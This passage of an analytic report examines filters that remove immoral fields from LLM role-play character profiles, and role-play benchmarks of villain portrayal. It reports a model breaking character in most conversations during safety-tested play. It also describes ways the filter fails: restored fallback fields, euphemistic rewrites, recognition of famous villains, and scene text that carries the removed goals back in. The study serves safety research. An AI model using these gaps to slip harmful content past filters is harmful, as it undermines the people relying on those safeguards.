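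The reverse error is just as likely. "Despises informers" expresses much the same attitude as the phrase about brothers, but as a concern about betrayal, and Betrayal is a vice label. A rule that deletes any field with a vice label would therefore delete this phrase and keep the one about brothers. Keeping both or deleting both would be defensible, but the choice should not depend on whether the writer mentioned brothers or informers.

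The people who labelled the tweets may also have affected how MoralBERT treats loyalty. Ten of the 13 annotators described themselves as at least slightly liberal. On a questionnaire scored from 0 to 5, they gave loyalty an average weight of 1.86 and care 3.67. Hoover and colleagues think an annotator's ideology can probably influence such labels, but they do not show that it did here.

An antihero's profile mixes good and bad principles in the same entry. For example, a vigilante's Morality field might read "kills murderers who escape the courts, but never harms an innocent person". This entry expresses concern about harm, care and justice, and the filter has to keep or delete all of it. Deleting it removes the support for killing but also the rule that protects the innocent. Any entries about firearms and hatred of criminals may remain, so the filtered profile describes a vigilante with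 fewer scruples than the original. The model's training may supply the missing restraint.

A single score has the same problem, because GPT-4o must still place the vigilante on one side of the boundary. Jun and colleagues acknowledge that their two categories may not capture antiheroes. In *Morality is Non-Binary*, Park, Liscio and Murukannaiah (2024) similarly criticize research that reduces morality to a scale from right to wrong.

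Splitting a field into separate claims before classifying it would help with the vigilante, since the filter could delete the first half of the sentence and keep the second. Splitting is also practical, since Jun and colleagues had a model split every profile this way to measure its complexity. But the filter would then have to classify nearly 150 facts in an average profile instead of 23 fields, with less context for each decision. Without the rest of the profile, it might not be able to tell whether "leaves no witnesses" describes an assassin or a shy violinist who practises alone.

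### Deleted fields that return

The fallback list can let immoral content through, which is a gap if this procedure is used as a safety filter. Jun and colleagues guarantee only that the filtered profile contains no field that is both immoral and disposition-sensitive. A field is disposition-sensitive if role-play scores fall as more characters in a scene have immoral entries in that field. If the scores hardly fall, the field is disposition-robust and may serve as a fallback, even if its content is immoral.

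Suppose the filter removes 19 of the 23 fields in a torturer's profile, leaving only likes, dislikes, worldview and commonly felt emotions. None of these four is on the fallback list, so the filter must have deleted all ten fallback fields. If it restores them all, the profile has 14 fields, ten of which MoralBERT classified as immoral. Jun and colleagues do not specify whether the filter restores the whole list or only enough fields to reach six, but even in the second case it restores two of the fields classified as immoral.

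The restored text could be among the most harmful in the profile. A Skills field may list poisons and interrogation. The field for behaviour in conflict may describe threats against people's families, and the list of negative relationships may name the people the character plans to kill. The entry under the harmless-sounding heading Openness might read "endlessly inventive in devising new torments".

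Fallback fields can contain immoral content because the list reflects how well models play a character, not how much harm the content could do. The evidence that the Big Five fields are safe is weaker still, because GPT-4o's ratings for them do not measure morality. Stable scores for introverted characters are little evidence that the text under Extraversion is safe.

A robust field may even be the more worrying kind for safety. If a model plays immoral entries in a field just as well as moral ones, alignment training apparently does little to suppress them. Restoring that field would then return the content that the model performs most readily. This is an inference from role-play scores, and a direct test would have to measure how harmful the output is.

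The gap matters much less in contrastive decoding, the filter's original use, because a restored field appears in both profiles and contributes little to the difference between them. A safety filter uses only the filtered profile, so everything in it reaches the model.

The simplest fix is to drop the fallback step and accept a sparse profile. A developer could instead write harmless replacements for the restored fields. Either way, the Personal Attributes also need checking because the procedure never classifies them. For example, it would keep an Appearance field that mentions a necklace of human teeth.

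### Deleting, neutralising or reversing a field

Instead of deleting an immoral entry, a developer can replace it with a neutral one or with its moral opposite. Jun and colleagues did the last of these in an experiment on how morality affects role-play quality. Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote the fields of immoral characters to make them ethical and compassionate, and those of moral characters to make them cruel and antisocial. The rewriting had to follow strict rules:

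- The new text must be within 5% of the original length.
- It must contain the same number of separate facts.
- It must be equally specific, with comparable details in place of any that no longer fit.
- It must keep the tone, sentence structure and punctuation pattern of the original.

These rules prevent other differences from distorting the comparison. If a rewritten profile were shorter or vaguer, that might change the role-play score regardless of the character's morality. Reversing only the Goal or Morality field was enough to change the scores, so these short entries do affect the performance.

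The table applies each method to the shortened version of Moriarty's goal. The neutral and reversed versions both keep the original's four aims and its length of 27 words.

| Method | Goal field |
|---|---|
| Original | To run a criminal empire across London and beyond, stay invisible to the police, prove himself the cleverest man alive and eliminate anyone who threatens his organisation |
| Deletion | (no entry) |
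| Neutral rewriting | To run a shipping company across London and beyond, stay invisible to the press, prove himself the cleverest man alive and outbid anyone who threatens his business |
| Reversal | To run a charitable network across London and beyond, stay unknown to the people he helps, train the cleverest poor students and protect anyone whom criminals threaten |

Deletion is the easiest method to audit. Every remaining sentence comes from the original profile, so the filter cannot introduce a new problem, and a person can check its work by reading what it removed. But a model that recognises Moriarty can still add his criminal empire back after the filter deletes it.

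A neutral goal gives the model something else to pursue. The shipping magnate is still secretive, vain and competitive, so he can still be Holmes's rival. But Jun and colleagues' instructions allow only moral and immoral versions, so a developer would have to define "neutral" and check that the rewriting model follows the definition. One likely failure is euphemism. "Remove anyone who threatens his organisation" matches the original's length and style and sounds milder, but means the same.

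Some rules that make a good experiment are unhelpful in a safety filter. Requiring the same number of facts forces the rewriting model to invent a replacement for every crime it removes. Requiring equal detail can keep the new text too close to the old. For example, the model might change a plan to poison a reservoir into a plan to inspect one, but keep the location and pumping schedule. A safety filter should be free to make the text shorter and vaguer.

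Reversal excludes the criminal most firmly, but it creates a different character. If only the goal changes, the philanthropist still has Moriarty's name and enemies, and perhaps his contempt for other lives. These entries conflict with the new goal, and the result may depend on which entries the model follows. Reversing every field except the Personal Attributes, as Jun and colleagues also did, removes most of the contradictions and leaves a benevolent man named Moriarty.

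Their results don't show how the three methods compare on safety. They report overall role-play scores for the reversed profiles, did not try neutral versions, and did not measure harm when a model plays a character from the filtered profile alone. For a mixed entry like the vigilante's, though, rewriting has a clear advantage over deleting the field, because it can change the first clause to "exposes murderers who escape the courts" while keeping the promise never to harm an innocent person.

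## What the remaining traits still tell the model

Deleting Moriarty's goal and moral outlook removes the statement of what he wants, but it does not tell the model that he wants nothing. The model still has to give him something to do in each scene. It draws on the remaining entries, on the scene and on what it learned in training. His disposition, the moral direction of his character, can survive the filter by three routes:

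- The model may recognise the character. The name "James Moriarty" is probably enough to bring back a criminal mastermind.
- The remaining traits may be ones that tend to go with bad values, such as cunning or coldness.
- The remaining abilities can serve any goal, including a criminal one that the model, the scene or the user supplies.

The opposing hypothesis, benign completion, is that an aligned model fills in the missing details with harmless ones. If the description leaves out his goal, Moriarty might become a reserved professor who enjoys difficult problems and is a little vain about solving them. No published experiment seems to test this directly, but several are relevant to parts of it.

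### How weak clues add up

Suppose the model treats each entry as evidence about whether the character is a villain. Bayes' rule then gives

O = O₀ × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

O₀ is the odds that the character is a villain before the model reads the profile, and O is the odds afterwards. Each L is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often an entry appears in villains' profiles than in other characters' profiles. An entry with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The formula assumes that the entries are independent within each group, but real traits rarely are.

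Suppose the starting odds are 1 to 19, a probability of 5%. Composure has a ratio of 1.5, skill in strategy has a ratio of 2, and managing agents who never meet him has a ratio of 8. Together these traits multiply the odds by 24 and raise the probability to about 56%, although none of them is explicitly criminal. If the name has a ratio of 500, adding it raises the probability above 99%.

Under benign completion, the starting odds are lower. If alignment training has reduced them to 1 to 199, the three abilities raise the probability to only 11%, but the name still raises it to 98%. These figures are invented, and a language model does not explicitly apply the formula, but they show how both hypotheses could be right. The model could play an obscure villain as harmless and still restore a famous one's villainy.

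### When the model knows the character

When the model has a full profile, the character's name has little effect. Jun and colleagues paired each well-known character with the most similar invented one and swapped their names, ages, genders, origins and appearances, but kept the other fields. In two models, average scores changed by less than 0.2 points on PersonaGym and by about one point at most on CoSER, where moral and immoral characters differ by more than eight points. Famous characters were also no more toxic than invented ones, and the two groups' Toxicity Control scores differed by at most 0.15 in each of five models.

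Jun and colleagues caution that these results apply to rich profiles and may not hold for sparser ones. A filtered profile is sparser because it lacks the character's goal. When a profile describes the goal in detail, the model doesn't need to recall it from Conan Doyle's stories, but once the filter has deleted that description, the stories may be the best source left.

The same group looked for signs of such recall in Qwen3-8B by measuring attention, which is how a model weighs earlier text when computing the next token. They divided each part's share of the attention by its share of the text's length, so a value of 1 means attention in proportion to size. The value for the text the model was currently writing rose from 65 in 6-turn scenes to 72 in 24-turn scenes for famous characters, and from 56 to 64 for invented ones. Jun and colleagues conclude that the model relies more on knowledge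 from training when the character is famous. This is weak evidence, because attention doesn't measure what the model recalls, and attention to the profile also rose slightly.

*In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, by Berczi, Kim and colleagues, reports experiments with biographical facts about Adolf Hitler, each harmless on its own. The researchers put these facts in the prompt of Llama 3.3 70B as questions and answers, without training the model further. With about six facts, the model identified itself as Hitler half the time. Its alignment score on unrelated questions fell from about 92 to about 53 as it adopted the persona, and was only 20 to 30 with 32 facts. GPT-4.1 also adopted the identity, up to about 90% of the time, but its alignment score fell only to between 70 and 80.

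The Hitler identity became more common as the number of facts increased, following an S-shaped curve. The odds formula produces such a curve if each fact multiplies the odds by a similar amount. Early facts barely raise a low probability, the next few raise it quickly, and later ones add little because it is already high.

This work followed an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on facts of this kind. According to *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026), they reported that the model called itself Hitler and expressed extreme views. Because they trained the model rather than prompting it, the experiment by Berczi and colleagues is much closer to what a filter has to handle. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* also disputes that the fine-tuned model had a coherent persona. The model was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when users asked "Who am I?" as when they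 asked who it was. It seemed to bring up Hitler and Nazism in any context, without consistently playing Hitler.

Moriarty's filtered profile could easily contain six identifying facts. It might still mention his chair of mathematics, his treatise on the binomial theorem, his feud with Holmes and the swaying of his head. A developer would therefore have to change his name, his associates' names and any other details that point to him. However, Berczi and colleagues used facts that all match one exceptionally notorious man. A profile of a minor villain from a little-read novel may never reach the threshold, however many facts it retains.

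### Traits that tend to go with bad values

Yi and colleagues labelled the characters in their benchmark, Moral RolePlay, with traits that they classed as positive, neutral or negative. The test set has 200 characters at each of four moral levels. The table gives the label counts and shows what would remain if a filter deleted every negative label.

| Moral level | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Share remaining |
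|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 869 | 359 | 2 | 99.8% |
| Flawed but good | 521 | 617 | 89 | 93% |
| Egoists | 81 | 602 | 514 | 57% |
| Villains | 34 | 401 | 934 | 32% |

Villains would keep 435 of their 1,369 labels, or about two each instead of seven. Yi and colleagues give "ambitious" and "cunning" as examples of neutral traits that a villain uses for malicious ends. But good characters have these traits too. Jean Valjean, the reformed convict of *Les Misérables*, is one of the benchmark's moral paragons, and his labels include "ambitious" alongside "kind" and "merciful".

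Neutral labels make up 29% of the total for both paragons and villains. The shortage of virtues distinguishes a filtered villain. The average paragon has more than four positive labels, while at most about one villain in six has any. A model might infer bad character from a profile that mentions ambition and cunning but no kindness. The counts don't measure whether models do this, and a neutral replacement trait, such as "fond of dogs", might prevent it.

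Personality descriptions can also change how toxic a model's text is, even when they mention no goal. In *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) prompted three models with descriptions of people who score high or low on one trait from HEXACO, a psychological framework. Its six traits are honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness to experience. The models' answers to a standard questionnaire shifted accordingly.

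The models then continued 1,199 openings from the most challenging part of RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web sentences. Perspective API, an automatic tool, estimated the probability that each continuation was toxic. The table gives the average probabilities, multiplied by 100, for four of the six traits.

| Personality in the prompt | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
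| None | 13.2 | 21.2 | 26.1 |
| High agreeableness | 6.4 | 9.1 | 10.6 |
| Low agreeableness | 33.0 | 31.8 | 36.7 |
| High openness | 8.6 | 11.3 | 17.5 |
| Low openness | 13.0 | 18.4 | 25.5 |
| High extraversion | 9.5 | 11.2 | 14.1 |
| Low extraversion | 10.1 | 15.5 | 16.9 |
| High honesty-humility | 8.3 | 12.1 | 15.5 |
| Low honesty-humility | 11.9 | 11.5 | 18.1 |

Low agreeableness raised toxicity by an average of 13.67 points. It also made the models more prejudiced on a separate test of ambiguous questions about social groups, where Llama's average bias score rose from 1.5% to 6.4%. In HEXACO, a disagreeable person is critical, stubborn and slow to forgive. These traits are not clearly immoral, so a moral classifier may well leave them in a villain's profile.

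Openness and extraversion are on the filter's fallback list because they affect toxicity but hardly affect role-play scores. The difference between high and low openness was 4 to 8 points in each model.

Low honesty-humility made the models flatter people excessively, which Perspective API does not count as toxic. The share of GPT-4o-mini's continuations with a positive tone rose from 35% to 82%, and its toxicity fell slightly. A character who manipulates people through flattery could therefore pass both the filter and a toxicity check while influencing them in the gradual way that is hardest to detect.

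The experiment used one exaggerated trait at a time and had the models complete sentences rather than play characters in scenes, so the effects may differ in size for a profile with 20 other fields. Still, the effects appeared in all three models, so a description that contains no values may still be harmful.

Harsher descriptions have larger effects. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models*, told four Chinese models to imitate various personas while talking about 240 social groups, and collected over 1.4 million texts. Some personas were short descriptions, such as "a bad person", and others were public figures. The group measured the effect of the short descriptions as a ratio:

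r = toxicity with the persona / toxicity without a persona

Liu and colleagues compared the toxicity of replies with and without a persona, using the same request about the same social group, and took the median ratio. For Qwen-Turbo, the ratio for a "hateful" persona was about 9.4 when the request was to say something toxic. For DeepSeek-V3, the ratio for a "nasty" persona exceeded 10 even with milder requests. Hunyuan refused far more often, and its ratio usually stayed between 1 and 1.3. Ernie's ratio exceeded 40 in one case, but mainly because its toxicity without a persona was close to zero. *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, the 2023 paper from which the personas were taken, had found increases of up to six times.

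These large ratios are better evidence for filtering than against it, because a filter would delete "hateful" and "nasty". A smaller result in the same work concerns gender, one of the Personal Attributes that the filter always keeps. Where refusal rates differed significantly by the persona's gender, the models refused more often when playing women. The cause may be the particular women and men on the list rather than gender itself, but the result shows that Personal Attributes are not necessarily neutral for safety.

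### Whether a model separates values from traits

If a model represented a character's values and personality separately, deleting one might leave the other unaffected. Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, looked for this separation in Llama3-8B. They gave the model statements that would suit someone with a particular personality trait, ethical theory or political view. For each statement, they recorded the 4,096 numbers (activations) that the model's last layer produced at the final token. They searched for the activations that best distinguished each group of statements.

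The activations that marked out ethics did not overlap with those that marked out personality. The five ethical theories, which included utilitarianism and moral nihilism, shared 719 activations, or 17.55% of the total, while each had only 15 to 57 of its own. This suggests that the model separates ethics from personality better than it separates one ethical theory from another.

This is mildly encouraging for a filter, but the separation may only reflect subject matter, since statements about moral philosophy use different words from statements about enjoying parties. The ethical statements concerned theories, not cruelty or greed, and the model was reading single sentences instead of playing a character. Cintas and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds correlations, and they did not alter the activations to see whether the output changed.

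Even if a model represented traits completely separately, it could still infer one from another. For example, it can represent "is cunning" and "wants power" in entirely different places and still assign a higher probability to the second after reading the first.

### Abilities without a stated goal

Kant's cool scoundrel is dangerous because his composure serves a bad will. A filtered profile omits the character's will, so the model has to get it from another source. If the scene opens in a bank vault at midnight, a gifted strategist will probably plan a burglary even though his profile never mentions theft. The list of negative relationships may have the same effect, because a character with enemies and a talent for planning has an obvious use for that talent. A user can also supply the goal by asking the professor how he would get a poison past the guards.

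It is less clear how much danger the abilities themselves add. When Dong and colleagues told a model to play a struggling mathematics student, its score hardly fell, which suggests that a Skills field has little effect on a model's knowledge. The field may matter more by giving the model an excuse within the story to answer a dangerous question.

The role-play scores hint that these fields convey more than competence. In Jun and colleagues' scenes, scores fell as more of the characters had immoral entries under Abilities. The decline was smaller than for Motivations but larger than for Personality Traits. However, characters with sinister abilities usually have sinister goals too, so this comparison cannot separate the two effects.

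If abilities keep a villain dangerous, the harm should appear mainly in instructions someone could use. Threats and insults depend more on temperament, and a calm strategist with no stated grudge has little reason to threaten or insult anyone.

### Why the model may fill in something harmless

There is good reason to expect a model to fill in missing goals with benign ones. Preference training roughly halved an Olmo 3 model's fidelity to immoral characters, even though their profiles fully stated their goals and values. If training can weaken the effect of written goals that much, it should more easily lead the model to a benign goal when the profile states none.

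The HEXACO results also support the hypothesis. Averaged over the three models, ten of the twelve personality descriptions, including low honesty-humility, low extraversion and low openness, made the text less toxic than having no description. Low emotionality made almost no difference, and only low agreeableness increased toxicity substantially. An unflattering personality was evidently not enough to make the models hostile. However, the models without a description were continuing provocative web text, and almost any instruction might have made them write more like an assistant again.

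A model that fails to play a villain faithfully does not necessarily play someone kinder, which weakens the case for filtering. Yi and colleagues observe that models often replace subtle malice with superficial aggression. If Moriarty's description were filtered, the model might drop his schemes and make him rude instead, a less faithful portrayal but no less abusive.

Alignment training did not prevent the change of persona in the experiment by Berczi and colleagues either. Both models had received this training and still adopted the Hitler identity. But their alignment scores fell by very different amounts, which suggests that the tendency towards harmless behaviour varies considerably between models, so a filter that works well with one may have little effect on another.

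Benign completion is most plausible for an invented character with a mixed personality, in a scene that does not call for a crime. The model then has little evidence of villainy, and its habits as an assistant are the strongest remaining influence. Benign completion is least plausible for a famous villain whose enemies and mannerisms remain in the profile.

### Reversing one field at a time

In the closest thing to a test of what the remaining fields convey, Jun and colleagues reversed the morality of profiles. For immoral characters, they first rewrote every field except Personal Attributes, then only Motivations, and finally only Morality or only Goal. The table shows how much each change raised the average role-play score.

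| Fields rewritten | Qwen3-235B, PersonaGym | Qwen3-235B, CoSER | DeepSeek-v3.2, PersonaGym | DeepSeek-v3.2, CoSER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All except Personal Attributes | +0.26 | +3.47 | +0.34 | +1.79 |
| Motivations | +0.13 | +2.37 | +0.33 | +1.79 |
| Morality only | +0.12 | +2.23 | +0.32 | +0.59 |
| Goal only | +0.10 | +0.33 | +0.33 | +1.15 |

For DeepSeek, rewriting only the three Motivations fields had almost the same effect as rewriting all 23, even though the other 20 still described an immoral character. The two CoSER gains are identical to two decimal places, which may be a coincidence or a reporting error. For Qwen, rewriting the other 20 fields accounted for half of the total gain on PersonaGym and about a third on CoSER.

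The most important field also differs between models. On CoSER, Qwen gained far more from a new moral outlook than from a new goal, whereas DeepSeek gained more from the goal. A filter that deleted only goals would remove a field that made almost no difference to Qwen's scenes.

The remaining fields matter more when moral characters are rewritten to be immoral. Making only the Motivations field immoral lowered DeepSeek's PersonaGym score by 0.14 points, compared with 0.62 when every field changed. On CoSER, the same change lowered DeepSeek's score by 15.53 points and Qwen's by 12.17, compared with 19.89 and 22.17 when every field changed. A moral character's other traits evidently still influence the portrayal after its motivations become immoral, so it would be surprising if an immoral character's other traits had no influence after the filter deleted its motivations.

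These results have only limited relevance to filtering. Deleting a field probably has a weaker effect than reversing it, because deletion leaves a gap where reversal gives the model a new goal. The rewritten profiles also kept the characters' names, so they show that a moral description can influence the model despite a villain's name, but not how the model behaves when it has the name without an opposing description.

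The scores mainly measure role-play quality, not harm. PersonaGym is a partial exception because its Toxicity Control rubric accounts for about nine-tenths of the difference between moral and immoral characters in these two models. Qwen's gain of 0.13 from new Motivations could come entirely from less toxic answers, but only if its Toxicity Control score for immoral characters rose by 0.65, from 3.41 to 4.06.

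DeepSeek's gain of 0.33 in the five-rubric average cannot come from that rubric alone. DeepSeek's immoral characters started at 3.61 on it, so a perfect 5 would have raised the average by only 0.28. Jun and colleagues do not report the rewritten profiles' scores by rubric. Publishing them would be an easy way to learn whether changing a villain's values reduces toxicity.

### An experiment that would settle the question

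A direct test would give the same model several versions of each immoral character's profile:

- the full profile
- the filtered profile, without any restored fallback fields
- the filtered profile with a new name and without other identifying details
- a profile from which the experimenters have deleted the same number of fields at random

Deleting fields at random is a way to check whether filtering works because it removes immoral content or only because it shortens the profile. The experimenters should choose characters who lose fewer than half their fields, since otherwise the random and filtered versions would be too similar. They should include both famous and invented villains. Renaming an invented character ought to change nothing, so these characters are a useful check on the method. Profiles of moral characters would show how much harm to expect without a villain.

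The experimenters would test every version with the same ordinary story scenes, requests for dangerous instructions, invitations to abuse a social group, and long conversations with a user. They would also ask "What do you want most?" many times, each in a fresh conversation, to see what goal the model fills in. They would score each kind of harm separately and always measure fidelity against the original profile.

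The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The model recognises the character | Filtering barely reduces harm for famous villains until the experimenters also rename them |
| The remaining traits suggest bad values | Harm stays above the level of moral characters after renaming, for famous and invented villains alike |
| The remaining abilities serve a new goal | Ordinary scenes become mild, but harm returns when the request supplies a criminal aim |
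| The model fills in a benign goal | Filtered villains are about as harmless as moral characters, with or without their names |

More than one explanation may hold, and the results may differ between models. The version with randomly deleted traits matters most to a developer deciding whether to build a filter. If random deletion reduces harm as much as filtering does, the moral classifier adds nothing, and the developer could just shorten the profile.

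## What removing a villain's values does to the portrayal

Language models play villains poorly even when they receive the full profile. Any loss from filtering should therefore be measured against that weak performance, not against the villain as originally written, such as Conan Doyle's Moriarty. Two research groups have measured how poorly models play villains and which parts of the character they portray worst.

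### Four moral levels

Yi and colleagues built their benchmark, Moral RolePlay, from the book scenes in the CoSER dataset. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, labelled every character with personality traits and one of four moral levels:

- Moral paragons are virtuous and altruistic.
- Flawed but good characters mean well but have personal failings or use questionable methods.
- Egoists put their own interests first without necessarily wishing anyone harm.
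- Villains set out to hurt others or cause chaos.

The full dataset contains 54,591 portrayals, but very few are of villains, so the group drew a balanced test set of 800 characters from 325 scenes. The scenes put each character's morality under pressure. In one, Jean Valjean must decide whether to let an innocent man be convicted for Valjean's past crimes. In another, Joffrey Baratheon rides through a starving and hostile crowd. The table gives the average fidelity across all the models.

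| Moral level | Share of full dataset | Average fidelity | Change from previous level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 23.6% | 3.21 | |
| Flawed but good | 46.3% | 3.14 | −0.07 |
| Egoists | 27.5% | 2.71 | −0.43 |
| Villains | 2.6% | 2.62 | −0.09 |

Nearly three quarters of the decline in portrayal quality occurs between flawed but good characters and egoists. Models portray malicious characters only a little worse than selfish ones. This fits the idea that the assistant manner causes the decline, since an assistant accommodates other people and an egoist doesn't, whether or not he commits any crime.

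The drop at this boundary was 0.65 for Qwen3-Max, 0.56 for Grok 4 and 0.30 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In an earlier version of the paper, Yi and colleagues also list a drop of 0.42 for OpenAI's o3.

In the scoring formula, each extra point of severity lowers a character's score by 0.5, or by 0.6 if it also makes the character's worst lapse more severe. The 0.59 difference between paragons and villains is therefore equivalent to about one extra point of severity per character, if they speak equally often. A single lapse can add up to five points of severity, so the effect, though consistent, is modest.

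The average score for villains hardly depends on the prompt or on whether the model reasons first. Villains averaged 2.61 when the prompt told the model "You are the character" and 2.60 when it told the model that it was playing a role. For the seven models that could reason at length before answering, doing so changed the villain average from 2.59 to 2.57.

Yi and colleagues argue that strong safety training disproportionately weakens a model's portrayal of villains, citing Anthropic's Claude models. Claude Opus 4.1 was near the top of Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes, but came 16th of 18 at playing villains. GLM-4.6 came first, with a score of 2.96. The villain ranking supports the argument only loosely, because Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 finished below every Claude model, and the group inferred the strength of safety training from reputation instead of measuring it.

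### Shouting instead of scheming

The kind of villain that appears also changes, which the averages don't show. Yi and colleagues describe a scene between Maeve and Erawan, two villains from Sarah J. Maas's *Throne of Glass* novels. In the original, Maeve tries to seduce Erawan to get into his tower. She takes the form of two other women, but he refuses her because she is his brother's wife.

Claude Opus 4.1 turned this into a shouting match, in which Maeve insults Erawan openly and he threatens to send her back in pieces. The judge model deducted 16 points of severity:

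| Character | Lapse | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Maeve | gives away the location of a key | 5 |
| Maeve | snarls and rages | 3 |
| Erawan | reveals sensitive family history | 4 |
| Erawan | becomes physically aggressive | 4 |

If Maeve speaks ten times, her fidelity score is 2.0.

More than half of the deducted points are for candour rather than aggression. Both schemers volunteer information that they have good reason to keep secret, as a helpful assistant would. Yi and colleagues suggest that safety training penalises deceptive language more heavily than ordinary hostility. They don't report how often models replace deception with other behaviour, but the average penalties of 3.41 for negative traits, 3.23 for neutral ones and 3.16 for positive ones are consistent with their suggestion.

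All 18 models in this comparison date from 2025 or earlier. *RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) tested three models, including the newer Gemma 4, as the antagonist in a game. The system prompt required the model to stay menacing and in character, keep the intensity suitable for the genre and respect the player's safety signals. GPT-5-mini played the users in 240 conversations with each model and judged the replies.

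Claude Haiku 4.5 broke character in 73% of its conversations, mainly when players used out-of-game controls or stepped outside the story. In some of those cases, a pause may have been the right response. The researchers' method also searches for situations that make a model fail, so the figure overstates how often the model would break character in ordinary play.

### The gap in whole scenes

Jun and colleagues found a gap between moral and immoral characters in all five models they tested on CoSER. The table gives the average over three rubrics (anthropomorphism, character fidelity and storyline quality), and its last column gives the gap in fidelity alone.

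| Model | Moral scenes | Immoral scenes | Gap | Fidelity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24.88 | 18.88 | 6.00 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3-235B | 38.06 | 29.66 | 8.40 | 10.12 |
| Mistral-Small | 35.04 | 29.15 | 5.89 | 11.34 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 26.81 | 20.28 | 6.53 | 7.66 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 (main results) | 44.82 | 35.60 | 9.22 | not given |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 (appendix) | 42.82 | 37.60 | 5.22 | 7.05 |

The paper gives two sets of figures for DeepSeek. The appendix figures are somewhat more credible because they match the averages of the separate rubrics. By those figures, DeepSeek's gap is the smallest of the five instead of the largest. They also undermine part of the rewriting experiment, in which DeepSeek's immoral characters gained 1.79 points on CoSER after every field except Personal Attributes was made moral. Measured from the appendix figure, they lost 0.21 points.

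The gap probably understates how much worse the models portray villains, because Jun and colleagues label whole scenes as "moral" or "immoral", and one of the three characters in a scene may not fit its label. When all three characters were immoral, Qwen3-8B scored about 16 and Mistral-Small about 25, each below its average for immoral scenes.

The models don't play decent people especially well either. If the fidelity score uses CoSER's formula unchanged, Qwen3-235B's 23.53 in moral scenes implies nearly 21 severity points for faults over 18 turns. Its score in immoral scenes implies about 23, so playing villains adds roughly two points to the faults already there.

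Much of the decline seems to come from the Motivations fields. The decline was steepest when the motivations were immoral, and changing only a good character's motivations lowered the scores sharply.

### Better scenes with less faithful villains

In Olmo 3.1, the fidelity gap widened mainly during preference training, but the other two rubrics developed differently. These are the scores for immoral scenes only:

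| Model after | Anthropomorphism | Character fidelity | Storyline quality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 6.02 | 13.44 | 26.66 | 15.37 |
| Preference training | 6.32 | 7.01 | 39.95 | 17.79 |
| Reinforcement learning | 10.56 | 7.58 | 42.72 | 20.28 |

During preference training, storyline quality rose by more than 13 points, while fidelity to the villains' profiles fell by almost half. A developer who looked only at the average score would conclude that the model had become better at portraying villains.

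Preference training also can't explain the whole gap. After supervised fine-tuning, immoral scenes already scored 4.53 points lower on the average of the three rubrics, about 70% of the final 6.53-point gap. For fidelity alone, only about a third of the final gap was present at that stage. Safety data in supervised fine-tuning and the difficulty of writing conflict may both contribute to the early gap.

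### PersonaGym mostly measures toxic speech

Jun and colleagues also report a gap on PersonaGym, the interview benchmark, where immoral characters score 0.20 to 0.36 points lower on a five-point scale. It looks like further evidence of poor acting, but the overall score is the average of five rubrics and one of them, Toxicity Control, rewards restraint. A drop on that rubric contributes a fifth of its size to the overall gap. For Qwen3-8B:

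1.88 / 5 ≈ 0.38

This is slightly more than the model's whole gap. The table shows the same calculation for the other models, using the rubric scores in the appendix.

| Model | Drop in Toxicity Control | Contribution to overall gap | Overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.88 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.48 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Mistral-Small | 1.27 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 1.22 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
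| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 1.32 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

On the four rubrics that grade the portrayal, scores for moral and immoral characters differ by less than 0.1 points on average in every model. Qwen3-8B and Olmo play the immoral characters slightly better. Immoral characters lose points on PersonaGym because they answer provocative questions in a toxic way, as their profiles often require.

That explanation doesn't apply to the CoSER gap, since none of the CoSER rubrics rewards restraint. The two results are compatible. In an interview, a model gives one answer at a time, and it can produce a nasty answer easily enough. In a scene of 18 turns, it has to keep the character's secrets and pursue the character's aim against resistance, and models are much worse at that.

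Jun and colleagues asked three people to grade samples from both benchmarks and told them to ignore whether a character's attitudes were morally desirable. On PersonaGym, the raters still gave immoral characters lower scores, 4.11 against 4.32 with a Qwen3 model and 4.21 against 4.34 with Mistral-Small. These gaps suggest that toxic speech isn't the only difference, but the sample included only about 20 characters of each kind, with one rater per character, so gaps of this size could easily be chance.

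The judge models may also be unreliable. *RP-Bench*, a community leaderboard based on about 2,000 votes, reports that users' rankings of models correlate slightly negatively with the rankings from every judge method tested. This casts more doubt on claims about which model plays the best villain than on the moral-immoral gap, which compares characters played by the same model.

### What a filter would probably cost

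No published experiment seems to have scored how faithfully a model plays villains from a filtered profile alone, so the harm to the portrayal has to be inferred from these results.

Removing a villain's values probably does little immediate harm to the portrayal, because goals and values are already what models portray worst. Maeve's profile described her as a master of manipulation with an insatiable ambition for power, yet the model had her give away the location of the key. Deleting that description could not have made this lapse much worse.

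But even a poorly expressed motive helps explain what a character does. Without it, Maeve's profile would describe an ancient, sophisticated and ambitious queen but not explain why she wants to enter Erawan's tower or why she would lie to get there. The model would have to find a reason in the scene description or make one up.

The scene description may restore much of what the filter removed from a villain's profile. Jun and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write their scenes from the characters' profiles, with instructions to show how the characters' goals shape the situation. A scene written from Moriarty's full profile would include his criminal plans even if his filtered profile did not. This would preserve the plot but defeat the filter. A developer has to decide whether to filter the scene as well, and an experiment that leaves it unfiltered will underestimate both how much filtering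 reduces harmful role-play and how much it weakens the portrayal.

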